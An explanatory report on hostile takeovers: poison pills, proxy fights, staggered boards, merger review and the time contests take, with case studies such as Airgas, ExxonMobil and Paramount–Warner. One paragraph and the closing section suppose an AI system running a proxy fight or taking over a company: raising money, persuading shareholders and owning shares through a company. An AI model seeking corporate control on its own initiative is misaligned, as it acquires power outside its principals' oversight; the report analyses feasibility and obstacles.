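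Critics mainly object to pills that block a straightforward cash offer. Lucian Bebchuk, a law professor who has long argued with Lipton about this, thinks shareholders should decide whether to accept such an offer, because directors may overrate their own company or want to keep their positions. Chandler acknowledged studies showing that boards tend to overvalue their companies. Gilson and Kraakman compared blocking a bid to gambling with the shareholders' money, and thought shareholders would be better off on average without such gambles unless judges examined them properly.

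The Airgas case gives some support to both sides. Chandler credited the pill with helping to push the offer from $60 to $70, an increase that would have been worth about $836 million to shareholders. But the pill then prevented them from accepting the offer. If the company was worth $78 a share, the board saved them from selling for about $670 million too little. Air Products' own candidates agreed with the board, which is good evidence that the directors weren't just protecting their jobs, though it doesn't prove that their valuation was right.

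Even if pills reliably led to higher offers, they could still leave shareholders worse off, because shareholders get no premium from a bid that fails or is never made. For example, raising the average premium from 30% to 40% would not make up for stopping more than a quarter of the bids that would otherwise have succeeded.

It is hard to tell how many bids pills prevent. American companies received at least 160 unsolicited bids in 1988 and fewer than 15 in 2019, according to Sidley. Sidley attributes the decline partly to the Airgas ruling and competition law, but mainly to the long rise in share prices, which made targets expensive. The dates support that view. Hostile bids peaked in 1988, when pills had already been legal for three years, and most of the decline came well before the Airgas ruling. Hostile bids rose again in 2020, after many share prices had fallen, even though boards could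 still use pills.

A pill can also shield managers from activist investors, who press for changes without trying to buy the whole company. Horvath notes that Williams's board adopted its pill as a precaution against them. According to Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann, the Delaware courts held that general concerns about activism did not justify it. A pill that discourages shareholders from challenging managers protects those managers more than one that only stops a bidder from buying control.

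## Proxy fights and staggered boards

A bidder that faces a poison pill can start a proxy fight to replace the directors, as Air Products did at Airgas. Activist investors use the same procedure to win a few board seats without buying the company. Both have to follow the company's election calendar, and missing one date can delay them by a year.

### From nomination to count

Most companies' bylaws require a challenger to name its board candidates between 120 and 90 days before the anniversary of the last annual meeting, according to Davis Polk's *SEC mandates universal proxy cards for contested board elections*. If a company with such bylaws meets on 15 May every year, the challenger has until mid-February. A federal rule sets a later deadline, 60 days before the anniversary, but it doesn't override the bylaws.

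| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 January | The company starts accepting nominations |
| 14 February | Nominations close |
| 16 March to 5 May | The record date falls in this period |
| 26 March | The company must have told the challenger whom it is nominating |
| 20 April | The challenger's proxy statement is normally due |
| Early May | Proxy advisers publish their recommendations |
| 15 May | Shareholders vote |

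The record date is the day on which someone must own shares to vote them at the meeting. The board chooses it, and in Delaware it must fall 10 to 60 days before the meeting. Anyone who buys shares later normally can't vote them, while the seller still can. A bidder therefore can't rescue a failing campaign by buying more shares in the last few days.

Each side sends shareholders a voting card and a proxy statement supporting its candidates. The challenger has until 25 days before the meeting to file its statement, or until five days after the company's own filing if that is later. It must also seek votes from the holders of at least two-thirds of the voting power, so it can't approach only a few friendly funds.

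Many large investors consult proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote. The two main ones, ISS and Glass Lewis, usually publish their recommendations about two weeks before a contested meeting. Their influence is declining, according to *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026). Wells Fargo and JPMorgan have stopped relying on them, and JPMorgan now has its own AI-driven voting platform. Glass Lewis will drop its standard voting policy in 2027. The three biggest managers of index funds, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, have each split their votes between two teams. So far the two teams at each firm often vote the same way, but campaigners can no longer assume they will.

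Shareholders can change their votes until the polls close, and only the latest proxy card counts. An inspector then tallies the votes, which can take days if the result is close.

### How the common ballot helps a challenger win one seat

Before September 2022, each side sent out a proxy card for its own slate. A shareholder who wanted some candidates from each side generally had to attend the meeting and vote there. The SEC's *Universal Proxy* (2021) changed this by requiring both sides' cards to list all the candidates. Shareholders can now mix the two slates, as Foley & Lardner's *SEC Adopts New Rules Requiring Universal Proxy Cards in Contested Director Elections* explains.

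Suppose a company nominates nine people for nine board seats and a challenger nominates three. The nine candidates with the most votes win. Holders of 55% of the votes prefer the company's slate, and holders of the other 45% want to replace three of its directors. If everyone votes for a whole slate, the challenger wins no seats. But if some of the company's supporters, holding 11% of the votes, think one of those three directors is weak and prefer the challenger's best candidate, a common ballot lets them swap the two. The candidate then gets 56% and the director 44%, so the challenger wins a seat even though the majority preferred the company's slate.

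To win a majority of the board, the challenger would have to unseat five directors this way. Saffari, in *2026 Proxy Season Review*, concludes that the common ballot has made a single seat easier to win and a majority nearly impossible. The claim about majorities is hard to test because few challengers try to win one. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Review*, counted 36 contests in the first half of 2026 at companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the American stock market by value. In only four of them did the challenger seek control of the board. A bidder's cash offer also gives shareholders a reason to replace the whole board, which an activist's new strategy usually doesn't.

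### How Engine No. 1 won three seats at ExxonMobil

In May 2021 Engine No. 1, a new investment fund, won three of the twelve seats on the board of the oil company ExxonMobil. The fund owned 0.02% of the shares, according to Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021). It had argued that Exxon had done badly for its shareholders and was not preparing for a decline in fossil fuel use, and had nominated four people, most with careers in energy.

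BlackRock owned 6.7% of Exxon, and Vanguard and State Street together owned 13.9%, according to Morningstar's *Exxon Battle Was About More Than Board Seats* (2021). The three firms had about a thousand times as many votes as Engine No. 1, and each supported at least two of its candidates. Their portion of the votes cast was probably even larger than their 20.6% stake. Small investors reportedly owned about 40% of Exxon, and they usually support managers, but many don't vote. If 30% of small investors' shares and 90% of all others were voted, the three firms cast almost a third of the votes.

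Fortune (2021) also concluded that the result depended on the largest institutions, although big public pension funds in California and New York backed the campaign too. The three index managers did not all vote the same way. BlackRock supported three of the candidates and Vanguard two (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?*, 2021), so one of the winners was elected without Vanguard's votes.

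Engine No. 1 drew on discontent that already existed among Exxon's shareholders. NYU Stern's *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021) notes that BlackRock had voted against some of Exxon's own candidates in 2020. BlackRock thought that the board lacked energy industry experience, but there were no other candidates to vote for that year. Engine No. 1 then supplied credible alternatives, and ISS endorsed three of them.

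The three seats gave Engine No. 1 influence over Exxon but not control. Three directors out of twelve can argue for a new strategy and see the company's internal figures, but they can't dismiss the chief executive on their own. The fund announced its campaign in December 2020, but it could not put anyone on the board until the shareholder meeting on 26 May 2021, however much support it won before then.

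A proxy fight might suit an AI that was good at persuasion, because it could make its case to thousands of shareholders at once and would need little money. It would still need a shareholder to nominate people willing to serve on the board, and it could not choose the date of the vote.

Companies can also organise the shareholders who support them. Exxon now lets small shareholders give a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends at every future meeting, and choose whether it covers contested elections. Crozier and colleagues report that only one other company has copied the scheme.

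### When shareholders can act before the annual meeting

Some companies let shareholders replace directors between annual meetings by calling a special meeting or by written consent, which means signing a document instead of meeting. Delaware law allows written consent unless the company's charter forbids it, but shareholders can call a special meeting only if the charter or bylaws allow it.

IBM used written consent against the software company Lotus in June 1995. It offered $60 a share in cash, more than double the market price, and when Lotus's board refused to remove its pill, IBM began collecting signatures to replace all six directors. Lotus looked for a white knight but agreed to sell for $64 a share less than a week after the offer. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, use the case to show how briefly a pill delays a bidder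 when shareholders can remove the board at once.

Acting early helps only if shareholders can remove directors without cause or outnumber them by adding seats. On a board of nine, for example, shareholders could add ten seats and fill them with the challenger's nominees, who would then hold ten of nineteen. If the company has blocked both options, the challenger must wait for the annual meeting, which can be 13 months away. The board normally sets the date.

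### Why a staggered board makes a bidder win twice

On a staggered board of nine directors, shareholders usually elect three each year for three-year terms. A challenger that wins all three seats at one annual meeting doesn't get a majority, six of nine, until it wins again at the next. Until then, the other six directors can keep the poison pill in place.

At the company that meets every 15 May, the wait depends on whether the bidder appears before or after nominations close in February:

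| Directors elected each year | Bidder appears just before nominations close | Bidder appears just after |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 3 months | 15 months |
| Three | 15 months | 27 months |

If all directors faced election together every three years, a bidder would wait about as long on average as with a staggered board, but could avoid most of the wait by timing the bid well. With a staggered board, the bidder must wait more than a year even with perfect timing.

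Bebchuk and colleagues argue that having to win two elections hinders a bidder even apart from the delay. Suppose a target is worth $100 a share today and will be worth either $130 or $70 in a year, with equal probability. In either case, it would be worth 20% more under the bidder's control. To win the first election, the bidder promises to pay $110 a share once it has control. If the target's value rises to $130, shareholders will refuse to sell at $110. If it falls to $70, they will accept, and the bidder will pay $110 for shares worth only $84 to it. The bidder therefore gets the company only when $110 is more than it wants to pay. With a single election a year from now, it could wait to see the new value and then make an offer that suited both sides.

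Real bidders don't have to commit to keeping an offer open for a year. Air Products could have let its offer for Airgas lapse at any time, and shareholders still elected its three candidates. The argument better explains why bidders give up between the two votes, since a lot can change in a year.

In August 1996, U.S. Surgical offered $18 a share for Circon, another maker of medical equipment. Circon's board adopted a poison pill. U.S. Surgical might have added new seats to the board, but this required the votes of two-thirds of all the shares. Circon's directors and employees owned about a quarter, so U.S. Surgical would have needed 89% of the rest. Instead it waited until October 1997 and won two seats.

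George Cloutier, a Circon director, later described the board's strategy as "we fight until the last minute, last day, last hour, and something will happen". In June 1998, four months before the second election, U.S. Surgical sold itself to Tyco, which had a policy against hostile takeovers and dropped the bid. Circon's shareholders did not benefit from the delay. Under pressure from investors who had bought shares hoping for a deal, the company sold itself that September for about $15 a share.

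### Do staggered boards keep companies independent?

Bebchuk and colleagues examined all 92 hostile bids for American companies that began and ended between 1996 and 2000. They read each target's charter and bylaws to see whether a bidder could get around its staggered board, for example by adding seats. Of the 56 staggered boards, 45 were effective, meaning a bidder would have to win two annual elections. They then compared the targets' outcomes nine months after each bid.

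| Outcome after nine months | Effective staggered board (45) | Other targets (47) |
|---|---|---|
| Still independent | 60% | 34% |
| Sold to the first bidder | 16% | 32% |
| Sold to someone else | 24% | 34% |

No bidder won two elections against an effective staggered board, and only U.S. Surgical won one. Targets with these boards stayed independent more often than other targets, and chance alone would produce such a large gap only about 1% of the time. The two groups differed in other ways, and the targets with effective staggered boards were typically more than twice as large. But the gap was about the same after the researchers adjusted for size, the premium and other defences.

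The study estimates that effective staggered boards reduced the returns of these targets' shareholders by 8% to 10%, because companies that stayed independent did worse than those that sold, and the boards did not win high enough premiums to make up for it.

A first victory can still make a board negotiate. In 2001, the timber company Weyerhaeuser won three seats on the staggered board of a rival, Willamette, which agreed to a friendly sale about six months later. The contest was still going on at the end of 2000, so it falls outside the sample.

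It is much less certain whether staggered boards are bad for companies in general. Several studies found that companies with staggered boards tended to have lower market values relative to their assets. But the low values might have led to the staggered boards, because cheap companies attract bids and their directors want protection.

In *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang used two rulings from the Airgas case to test whether staggered boards lower a company's value. The first ruling, in October 2010, allowed Airgas's second election to be held early, which weakened staggered boards at other companies too. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed it several weeks later. The share prices of affected companies moved in ways consistent with investors believing that staggered boards made those companies worth less.

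By contrast, the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2016) reports that companies became more valuable after adopting a staggered board, based on data for 1978 to 2015. Directors who feel secure may be more willing to make investments that take years to pay off. However, companies choose when to adopt a staggered board, and those that did may have had the most to gain from it. The price reactions to the Airgas rulings avoid that problem, but they reflect only what investors believed over a few weeks. Neither result contradicts the 2002 findings, because a staggered board could help most companies and still hurt the shareholders of the few that receive a hostile bid.

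Investors have largely sided with critics of staggered boards. In 1998, 58% of a large sample of major American companies had a staggered board. By the mid-2020s, only about one in ten of the large companies in the S&P 500 still had one, although they remained common at smaller and newly listed companies. In the first half of 2026, shareholders at Russell 3000 companies voted on eight proposals to abolish staggered boards and passed all of them, with average support of 82%, according to Marchis-Mouren and Lapore.

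### How often challengers win

Most activists who win board seats now do so without a vote. Settlements produced 89% of the seats they gained at American companies in 2025, and only eight activists won contested votes that year (Business Wire, 2026). In the first half of 2026, settlements accounted for 84 of 85 seats (Stoyanov, *M&A and AI Shape Shareholder Activism in 2026*, 2026). A smaller share of campaigns were producing seats than a year before, according to *Shareholder Activism Approaching the 2026 Midpoint* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

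| | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contests at US companies, first half | about 18 | 12 | Stoyanov |
| Contests at Russell 3000 companies, first half | 46 | 36 | Marchis-Mouren and Lapore |
| Campaigns that won seats, up to about midyear | 27% | 17% | Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance |
| Average time to reach a settlement, first half | 17 days | 36 days | Stoyanov |

Both counts of contests show a decline, but they differ by a factor of three in 2026, even though the lower one covers a wider group of companies. They must be based on different definitions of a contest. Perhaps one includes fights that ended soon after the challenger named its candidates.

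The 17% success rate includes many campaigns in which the challenger never nominated candidates. Challengers who nominate someone have better odds. Crozier and colleagues followed contests at companies worth at least $250 million and found that eleven had ended by 1 June 2026. In six of these, the challenger gained at least one board seat, five times through a settlement and once through a vote, at the supermarket chain Ingles Markets.

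Companies settle partly because the common ballot and the changes at index funds and proxy advisers have made votes harder to predict, so giving up one or two seats is safer than risking more in an election. But a settlement may be a bad deal for a bidder that wants the whole company, because the company will usually want a standstill agreement in return. This stops the bidder from buying more shares or nominating more directors for a time.

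Shareholders can also defeat a takeover that the board supports. In 2025 Two Seas Capital, which owned 6.2% of the data-centre company Core Scientific, persuaded other shareholders to vote down the company's sale to CoreWeave. Blocking a merger takes less support than winning control of a board, because unvoted shares count as votes against the merger.

### Rule changes proposed in 2026

On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed several changes to the rules on shareholder votes. None of the main changes affects the common ballot. The proposals were not yet in force on 20 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce commented on them in its *Letter on Proxy Solicitation Modernization* (2026).

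Before setting a record date, a company has to ask brokers how many of their clients hold its shares, so that it can send out enough voting materials. It must normally do this at least 20 business days ahead, and the SEC has proposed reducing that to five. The change could bring a special meeting forward by about three weeks. This would help a challenger in a hurry, but also a board that wanted to hold a vote before its opponents were ready.

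Another change would let companies cast more votes on shareholders' behalf. A bidder often proposes bylaw changes as well as candidates, as Air Products did when it tried to move Airgas's second election. The company can leave such a proposal off its own proxy card. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026), the proposed rule would let the company vote on that proposal with the shares of everyone who returned its card, as long as it disclosed how it would vote and included a box shareholders could tick to prevent this. Many shareholders would probably not tick the box.

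The SEC also wants to abolish Rule 14a-8, which makes companies include certain shareholder proposals in their voting materials. State law and each company's governing documents would then determine which proposals it had to include. Shareholders can't use the rule to nominate directors, but it gives them a cheap way to ask for an end to a staggered board or for the right to call special meetings. Without it, they might have to pay for their own campaign to put such a proposal to a vote.

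## How long hostile takeovers take and what the time is spent on

Paramount won over Warner's board 81 days after its public bid and completed the deal 302 days after that bid, or 387 days after its first private offer. The length of a hostile takeover is hard to interpret without the start and end points, and published averages often use different ones.

### Where to start and stop the clock

A hostile takeover starts, at the earliest, on the day the bidder buys its first share, but outsiders often don't know that date because small stakes stay secret. Elon Musk began buying Twitter shares on 31 January 2022, ten weeks before he offered to buy the company. UniCredit revealed its 9% stake in Commerzbank on 11 September 2024, but had bought some of those shares earlier.

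The first private approach is a better sign that a bidder wants the whole company. American companies describe these contacts in the documents they send shareholders about a merger, so the date usually comes out if there is a deal, but usually not if the target refuses and the bidder gives up. Most statistics start from the public bid because its date is known.

The length of a hostile takeover can be measured to the day the board agrees, the day the bidder owns a majority of the shares, or the day the deal closes. Some bidders never get the board's agreement. The Italian bank Monte dei Paschi made a hostile bid for its rival Mediobanca on 24 January 2025 and had 62% of the shares by 8 September, according to BSIC, a student finance club. Monte dei Paschi had originally required 66.7%, but in June it said that more than 35% would give it control in practice.

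UniCredit's takeover of Commerzbank has several plausible end dates. *Unicredit kontrolliert Commerzbank* (2026) concluded in July that UniCredit already had control in practice, because it had secured a majority at shareholder meetings. But UniCredit did not receive the shares from its offer until December, and it can't replace Commerzbank's directors until the special meeting planned for February 2027. Since corporate control is the power to choose directors, February is the best end date, seven months after July.

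### Average length and chance of success

Betton, Eckbo and Thorburn found in a 2008 survey chapter that successful takeovers of American companies took about 65 trading days, or three months, on average. According to *Takeover Duration and Negotiation Process* (Calcagno, de Bodt and Demidova, 2017), this figure covers 25,166 contests between 1980 and 2005 and is measured from the first public bid until the target's shareholders approve the merger. That approval can come long before the deal closes. By this measure, Paramount's takeover of Warner took less than five months, because Warner's shareholders voted in April.

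The median time to close a deal rose from about 5 months in 2005 to 6.4 months in 2024, according to McKinsey's *Decoding deal delays*, and the share of deals taking more than a year nearly tripled. McKinsey names regulatory scrutiny as a primary cause.

These figures leave out the private talks before a public announcement, which last about six months on average in an earlier study that Calcagno and colleagues cite. That study measures from when the seller hires a bank and considers which buyers to contact. Boone, De Maeseneire and colleagues (2024), in *Unravelling Bidding Strategies in M&A Transactions*, report an average deal duration of 110 days for 796 American takeovers between 2005 and 2016. The two studies may be measuring different parts of the process, so it would be a mistake to treat either figure as the standard length.

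Most of the deals in all these samples were friendly. Hostile bids tend to take longer, as do larger deals and those in which the bidder pays with its own shares. Hostile bids also fail more often. Betton and colleagues studied American takeover contests from 1973 to 2002. In the hostile ones, the first bidder won 34% of the time and a rival won 16%, so about half of the targets stayed independent.

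### Eight contests compared

The table below gives the dates of eight well-known contests. Four have not come up before: Vodafone's bid for the German telecoms and engineering group Mannesmann, Oracle's bid for the business software company PeopleSoft, the Spanish bank BBVA's bid for its smaller rival Sabadell, and the Canadian retailer Couche-Tard's bid for Seven & i, the Japanese owner of 7-Eleven. The end date is the day the deal closed or the bid failed, except for UniCredit, where it is the day the bank received the shares from its offer.

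| Contest | First private approach | Public bid | Board agreed | End | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone–Mannesmann | 14 Nov 1999 | 19 Nov 1999 | 3 Feb 2000 | 12 Apr 2000 | Bidder won |
| Oracle–PeopleSoft | – | 6 Jun 2003 | 12 Dec 2004 | 7 Jan 2005 | Bidder won |
| Air Products–Airgas | 15 Oct 2009 | 5 Feb 2010 | No | 15 Feb 2011 | Bidder gave up |
| Musk–Twitter | 13 Apr 2022 | 14 Apr 2022 | 25 Apr 2022 | 27 Oct 2022 | Bidder won |
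| BBVA–Sabadell | Apr 2024 | 9 May 2024 | No | 16 Oct 2025 | Too few shareholders accepted |
| Couche-Tard–Seven & i | By Aug 2024 | 19 Aug 2024 | No | 16 Jul 2025 | Bidder gave up |
| Paramount–Warner | 14 Sep 2025 | 8 Dec 2025 | 27 Feb 2026 | 6 Oct 2026 | Bidder won |
| UniCredit–Commerzbank | Early 2022 | 16 Mar 2026 | No | 3 Dec 2026 | Bidder holds 46.3% of votes |

Couche-Tard never made an offer directly to shareholders, so its clock starts when Seven & i revealed that it had received a proposal. These are the lengths in days:

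| Contest | First approach to end | Public bid to board's agreement | Public bid to end | Main delay after the public bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone–Mannesmann | 150 | 76 | 145 | Bargaining |
| Oracle–PeopleSoft | – | 555 | 581 | Merger review and a lawsuit |
| Air Products–Airgas | 488 | – | 375 | An annual meeting, then a court ruling |
| Musk–Twitter | 197 | 11 | 196 | Musk's attempt to withdraw |
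| BBVA–Sabadell | about 540 | – | 525 | Regulators' approvals |
| Couche-Tard–Seven & i | at least 331 | – | 331 | Bargaining |
| Paramount–Warner | 387 | 81 | 302 | Merger review and a lawsuit |
| UniCredit–Commerzbank | almost 5 years | – | 262 | Regulators' approvals |

The median contest in this group lasted a little over ten months from the public bid to the end, more than three times the average in the 2008 survey. This is partly because famous cases like these tend to be large, disputed or both.

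The time a board holds out is a poor guide to how long the whole takeover will take. Twitter's board accepted Elon Musk's offer after 11 days, but the deal took another 185 days to close. The American antitrust waiting period ended in early June 2022, and in July Musk announced that he was pulling out. Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase, and he did so on 27 October, a day before the judge's deadline.

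PeopleSoft's board resisted Oracle's takeover bid for a year and a half, but Oracle closed the deal less than four weeks after the board agreed. Most of the regulatory work was over before the board agreed. The Justice Department had sued to block the takeover in February 2004, and a federal judge rejected its case on 9 September, 461 days after Oracle's public bid. The board held out for another three months and got a higher price.

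### How merger review works

In a merger review, competition authorities decide whether a takeover would leave customers with too little choice. The main American law, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, requires the companies in most large deals to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and then wait 30 days before closing. The wait is 15 days for a cash tender offer.

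The law can also apply to a toehold. A buyer that wants influence over a company generally has to file before its stake is worth more than roughly $130 million, and has to tell the company that it is filing. That was less than 0.5% of Warner's shares at their price before the takeover rumours. A bidder for a very large company may therefore alert the board well before it reaches the 5% disclosure threshold. Many buyers use derivatives instead of shares, because derivatives normally don't count until the buyer turns them into voting shares.

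If either agency wants to know more, it sends the companies a second request, a long list of questions to answer and documents to produce. The companies can't close the deal until 30 days after they have both responded, or ten days in a cash tender offer. In any tender offer, the waiting period starts once the bidder has responded, even if the target hasn't, so a target that opposes the bid can't prolong the wait by responding slowly.

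Suppose a bidder files for a cash tender offer on 1 March and receives a second request on 16 March. If it takes four months to produce the documents, it can't close the offer before 26 July. The initial 15-day wait has grown to almost five months, of which the law fixed only 25 days.

The delay can be longer still, because companies often promise the agency extra time, hoping to avoid a lawsuit. *The Costs of M&A Antitrust Review and Acquirer Lobbying* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that deals without a second request took an average of 41 days to complete after the waiting period, while those with one took 171.5. Agencies investigate harder cases more closely, so some of these deals would have been slow anyway. Even after the researchers adjusted for differences between deals, though, a second request doubled the time from announcement to completion or withdrawal. The agencies eventually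 challenged 38.7% of the deals that received a second request.

The law firm Dechert tracks American merger investigations that end in a settlement, a lawsuit, an abandoned deal or a public statement explaining why the agency closed the case. In 2025 these took an average of 12.3 months from the deal's announcement, the longest on record, according to Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026). *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) reports an average of 9.9 months for the first half of 2026. Dechert now advises companies that expect a serious investigation to allow about ten months, plus another six to twelve if they want time to fight the agency in court. The tracker omits investigations that the agency closes without a public explanation, so the average second request may take less time than these figures suggest.

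The European Commission has 25 working days to complete the first stage of a merger review, or 35 if the companies offer concessions such as selling a factory. But this period starts only when the companies file a formal notification, and they usually discuss a draft with officials first. In 2025 these discussions averaged ten months in cases that ended with concessions at the first stage. The whole process in those cases averaged 11.9 months, although the official limit was seven weeks. In-depth investigations averaged 15.5 months, but there were only two.

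Most takeovers don't face this kind of scrutiny. Nearly 90% of the cases the Commission finished in 2025 went through a simplified procedure. A&O Shearman's *Fast or slow lane?* reports that unconditional first-stage clearances took an average of 18 working days that year across the jurisdictions it covers. A hostile bidder is more likely to face a long review if it is buying a competitor, as Paramount and Oracle were, than if it is an investment fund with no business in the industry.

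A deal can still face a lawsuit after a regulator's review ends. Twelve states sued Paramount after the Justice Department cleared its deal, and Dechert notes that several states had done the same to the broadcaster Nexstar a few months earlier. American merger lawsuits that reached a court decision in 2025 took 204 days on average.

### Four kinds of delay

The time in a hostile takeover is spent on statutory waiting periods, waits for scheduled meetings, decisions by regulators and courts, and bargaining. Several of these usually happen at once, so the contest is shorter than their combined length.

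Statutory waits, which are delays set by law or regulation, are usually the shortest part of a hostile takeover, though a bidder cannot shorten them by working faster. An American tender offer must stay open for 20 business days, and the 15-day antitrust wait fits inside that period. A bidder that faced no other delays could buy a company about a month after its public bid.

A statutory wait can also help the bidder. German law reopens a successful takeover offer for two weeks after the bidder publishes the first result, so that shareholders who held out can change their minds. UniCredit had received 12.51% of Commerzbank's shares when its first acceptance period ended on 16 June, according to trend.at's *UniCredit sichert sich mindestens 39,3 % an Commerzbank* (2026). By the end of the extra period, 17 days later, it had received 17.6%, so more than a quarter of those shares came in after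 the first deadline.

Scheduled shareholder meetings delay a takeover most when the bidder has to replace directors. Air Products waited 222 days from its public bid until Airgas's annual meeting, and would have had to wait until the following summer or later for the second meeting it needed. A meeting adds no time if something else holds up the deal for longer. Warner's shareholders voted two months after their board agreed, but regulators needed much longer.

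Decisions by regulators and courts caused the longest delays in most of the eight contests. BBVA needed 484 days to get approval from the European Central Bank and Spain's competition authority, government and stock market regulator before Sabadell's shareholders could accept its offer. The wait gave Sabadell time to make a better case for independence by raising its profit forecasts and agreeing to sell its British bank for cash, much of it for shareholders. Shareholders then had about a month to decide, and holders of only around a quarter of the shares accepted. The others may have been persuaded by Sabadell's case, or may simply have thought the price too low.

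Monte dei Paschi won Mediobanca in less than half the time BBVA spent on its bid. Both bids involved large banks under the same European supervisor, so the difference had more to do with national politics and competition law than with size or supervision. Spain's government opposed BBVA's bid and barred it from merging the two banks for at least three years, while Italy's government was a shareholder in Monte dei Paschi and favoured its plan.

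A court can also end a delay. Musk had little reason to hurry while he was trying to back out of the Twitter deal, until the approaching trial forced him to either close the deal or defend his withdrawal before a judge.

The time spent bargaining is harder to measure because the parties bargain while they wait for everything else. In the sample that Boone and colleagues studied, the average takeover involved 6.2 bids, and the price rose from 36% to 51% above the earlier market value. Higher first offers had no clear effect on how long the process took, though they led to fewer later increases and made the first bidder more likely to win.

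One reason may be that the parties need time to learn what the target is worth. In friendly talks, the bidder inspects the target's private accounts. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) found that exclusivity periods, during which the target agrees to negotiate with only one buyer, averaged 51 days in 2025, up from 39 over the previous three years. A hostile bidder usually can't see the private accounts, so it either takes the greater risk of bidding without them or spends time persuading the board to share them.

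A target's board that is willing to sell but thinks the offer is too low can also gain by delaying, because another buyer may appear. Calcagno and colleagues built a model of private negotiations and compared it with 870 American cases from 1994 to 2014. In their preliminary results, the model fits the data best if a new rival has about a 10% chance of appearing each month. If that chance stays constant, the probability that at least one rival appears is 47% within six months and 72% within a year.

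### Where Paramount's 387 days went

Paramount spent the first 85 days, from 14 September to 8 December 2025, making private offers. The public contest with Warner's board took the next 81 days. The minimum period the law requires for a tender offer ran during the first month of that contest, and merger review had also begun by then. Regulators and the states' lawsuit took up most of the remaining 221 days, from the merger agreement on 27 February 2026 to closing on 6 October.

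73% of the time in the public contest came after the board had agreed. Dechert says the Justice Department's investigation lasted eight months. It ended in June, so it would have begun around October 2025, before Paramount's bid was public. The states' lawsuit lasted from July until six days before closing.

Warner's board resisted Paramount for 81 days, but closing might have come only a little sooner if it had agreed on the first day. The Justice Department was already reviewing the tender offer during those weeks and had not finished when the board gave in. The board could perhaps have resisted for another month or two without changing the closing date, as PeopleSoft's board did while Oracle was in court. Warner's resistance changed the price and drew better guarantees from Paramount, but regulators had more influence over when Paramount took control.

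### What the figures leave out

The best statistics on length cover only completed takeovers, so they leave out contests like those over Airgas and Sabadell, in which nobody bought the target. This makes hostile bids look quicker than they are. Suppose ten companies receive hostile bids. Five sell after three months, and the bidders for the other five give up after 18 months. The completed takeovers took three months on average, but the ten contests together averaged ten and a half.

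Long contests are also more likely to fail. Giglio and Shue (2012) found that a merger's chance of ever closing falls rapidly once six months have passed since its announcement. Delay can cause failure, because the bidder's financing may run out or the target's price may rise. But bad deals also take longer, since regulators and shareholders have more to object to. A bidder in its seventh month therefore has reason to worry, but it can't infer from this finding how much an earlier finish would have improved its chances.

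Approaches that stay private are harder to count, because a board can refuse a bidder who then goes away, and neither has to tell anyone unless a disclosure rule applies. Among the non-binding proposals that HSF Kramer examined, only 14% of those from private equity firms in 2025 led to a binding deal, compared with an average of 45% over the previous four years. There were presumably other proposals that HSF Kramer did not know about.

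A staggered board and a ready poison pill may deter hostile bidders before they contact a company, so the statistics on length and success cover only bids that somebody thought could work. The 34% success rate for hostile first bidders therefore probably overstates the chances of a bidder that picks a target without regard to its defences.

Much of the competition is also missing from the public record. Only about 5% of American targets receive public offers from more than one bidder, according to research that Boone and colleagues cite, but about half negotiate privately with several bidders. An apparent three-month contest with one bidder may be the last stage of an auction that started the year before.

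Preparation starts even earlier. UniCredit was interested in Commerzbank nine years before its offer, and Air Products was interested in Airgas about two years before its first approach. Counting from the first private approach would miss the period in which the bidder chose the target and waited for a better price, although nobody worked on these bids full time for all those years.

Definitions of "hostile" also vary. In the data of Betton and colleagues, boards opposed 2% of first bids after 1990. Paul Weiss, a law firm, classed 14.1% of American public deals in 2025 as hostile or unsolicited. Most of that gap probably comes from including unsolicited offers, which are any the target did not ask for, even if its board soon accepts them. Some bids are also hostile for only part of their duration. Paramount's bid for Warner was hostile for 81 days and friendly for 221, but a database has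 to list it under one category.

Old averages also become less useful as the rules change. The 2008 survey includes deals from 1980, when American companies did not yet have poison pills. Merger reviews have been getting faster again since 2025. Akin (2026), another law firm, reports that Justice Department investigations in the first half of 2026 were on average about two months shorter than the FTC's. The department has also introduced an optional procedure in which companies first hand over the most important documents. About five weeks later, it decides whether to close the case, narrow it or carry out a full review. If this works as planned, it could save some bidders in Paramount's position several months, but states could still sue.

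## Which steps and delays would remain for an AI

An AI system in Paramount's place could probably have valued Warner and drafted its offers faster than a team of bankers and lawyers. It would still have needed money, a legal owner to hold the shares, banks willing to deal with it, shareholders willing to sell or vote its way, and approval from regulators. Other people control most of these, and some of them might treat an AI less favourably than a human bidder.

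### Money

An AI could earn the money for a takeover, borrow it, or manage it for someone else. *Human Indignity* suggests that a company run by an AI could invest for centuries, and estimates that a million dollars would grow to $1.6 trillion in 150 years at past rates of return. At that rate, about 10% a year, a million dollars would take about 122 years to reach $111 billion, the headline value of Paramount's winning bid.

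Borrowing is faster, but lenders have to trust the borrower. Even Paramount needed Larry Ellison's guarantee. An AI with no fortune and no record as a borrower would need a backer too, and the backer might prefer to keep control of the target.

An AI could make the bid cheaper. In the earlier example of a bid that costs $2 a share and raises the value of each share by $40, the bidder needs a 5% toehold to break even. If an AI cut the cost to 50 cents a share by doing most of the legal and financial work, a toehold of 1.25% would be enough. Some bids that now cost too much to attempt would become profitable, although the bidder would still pay interest on its loans.

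### Who would own the shares

US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, so an AI can't own shares in its own name. However, some legal scholars think existing law already allows software to direct a company, which can own shares.

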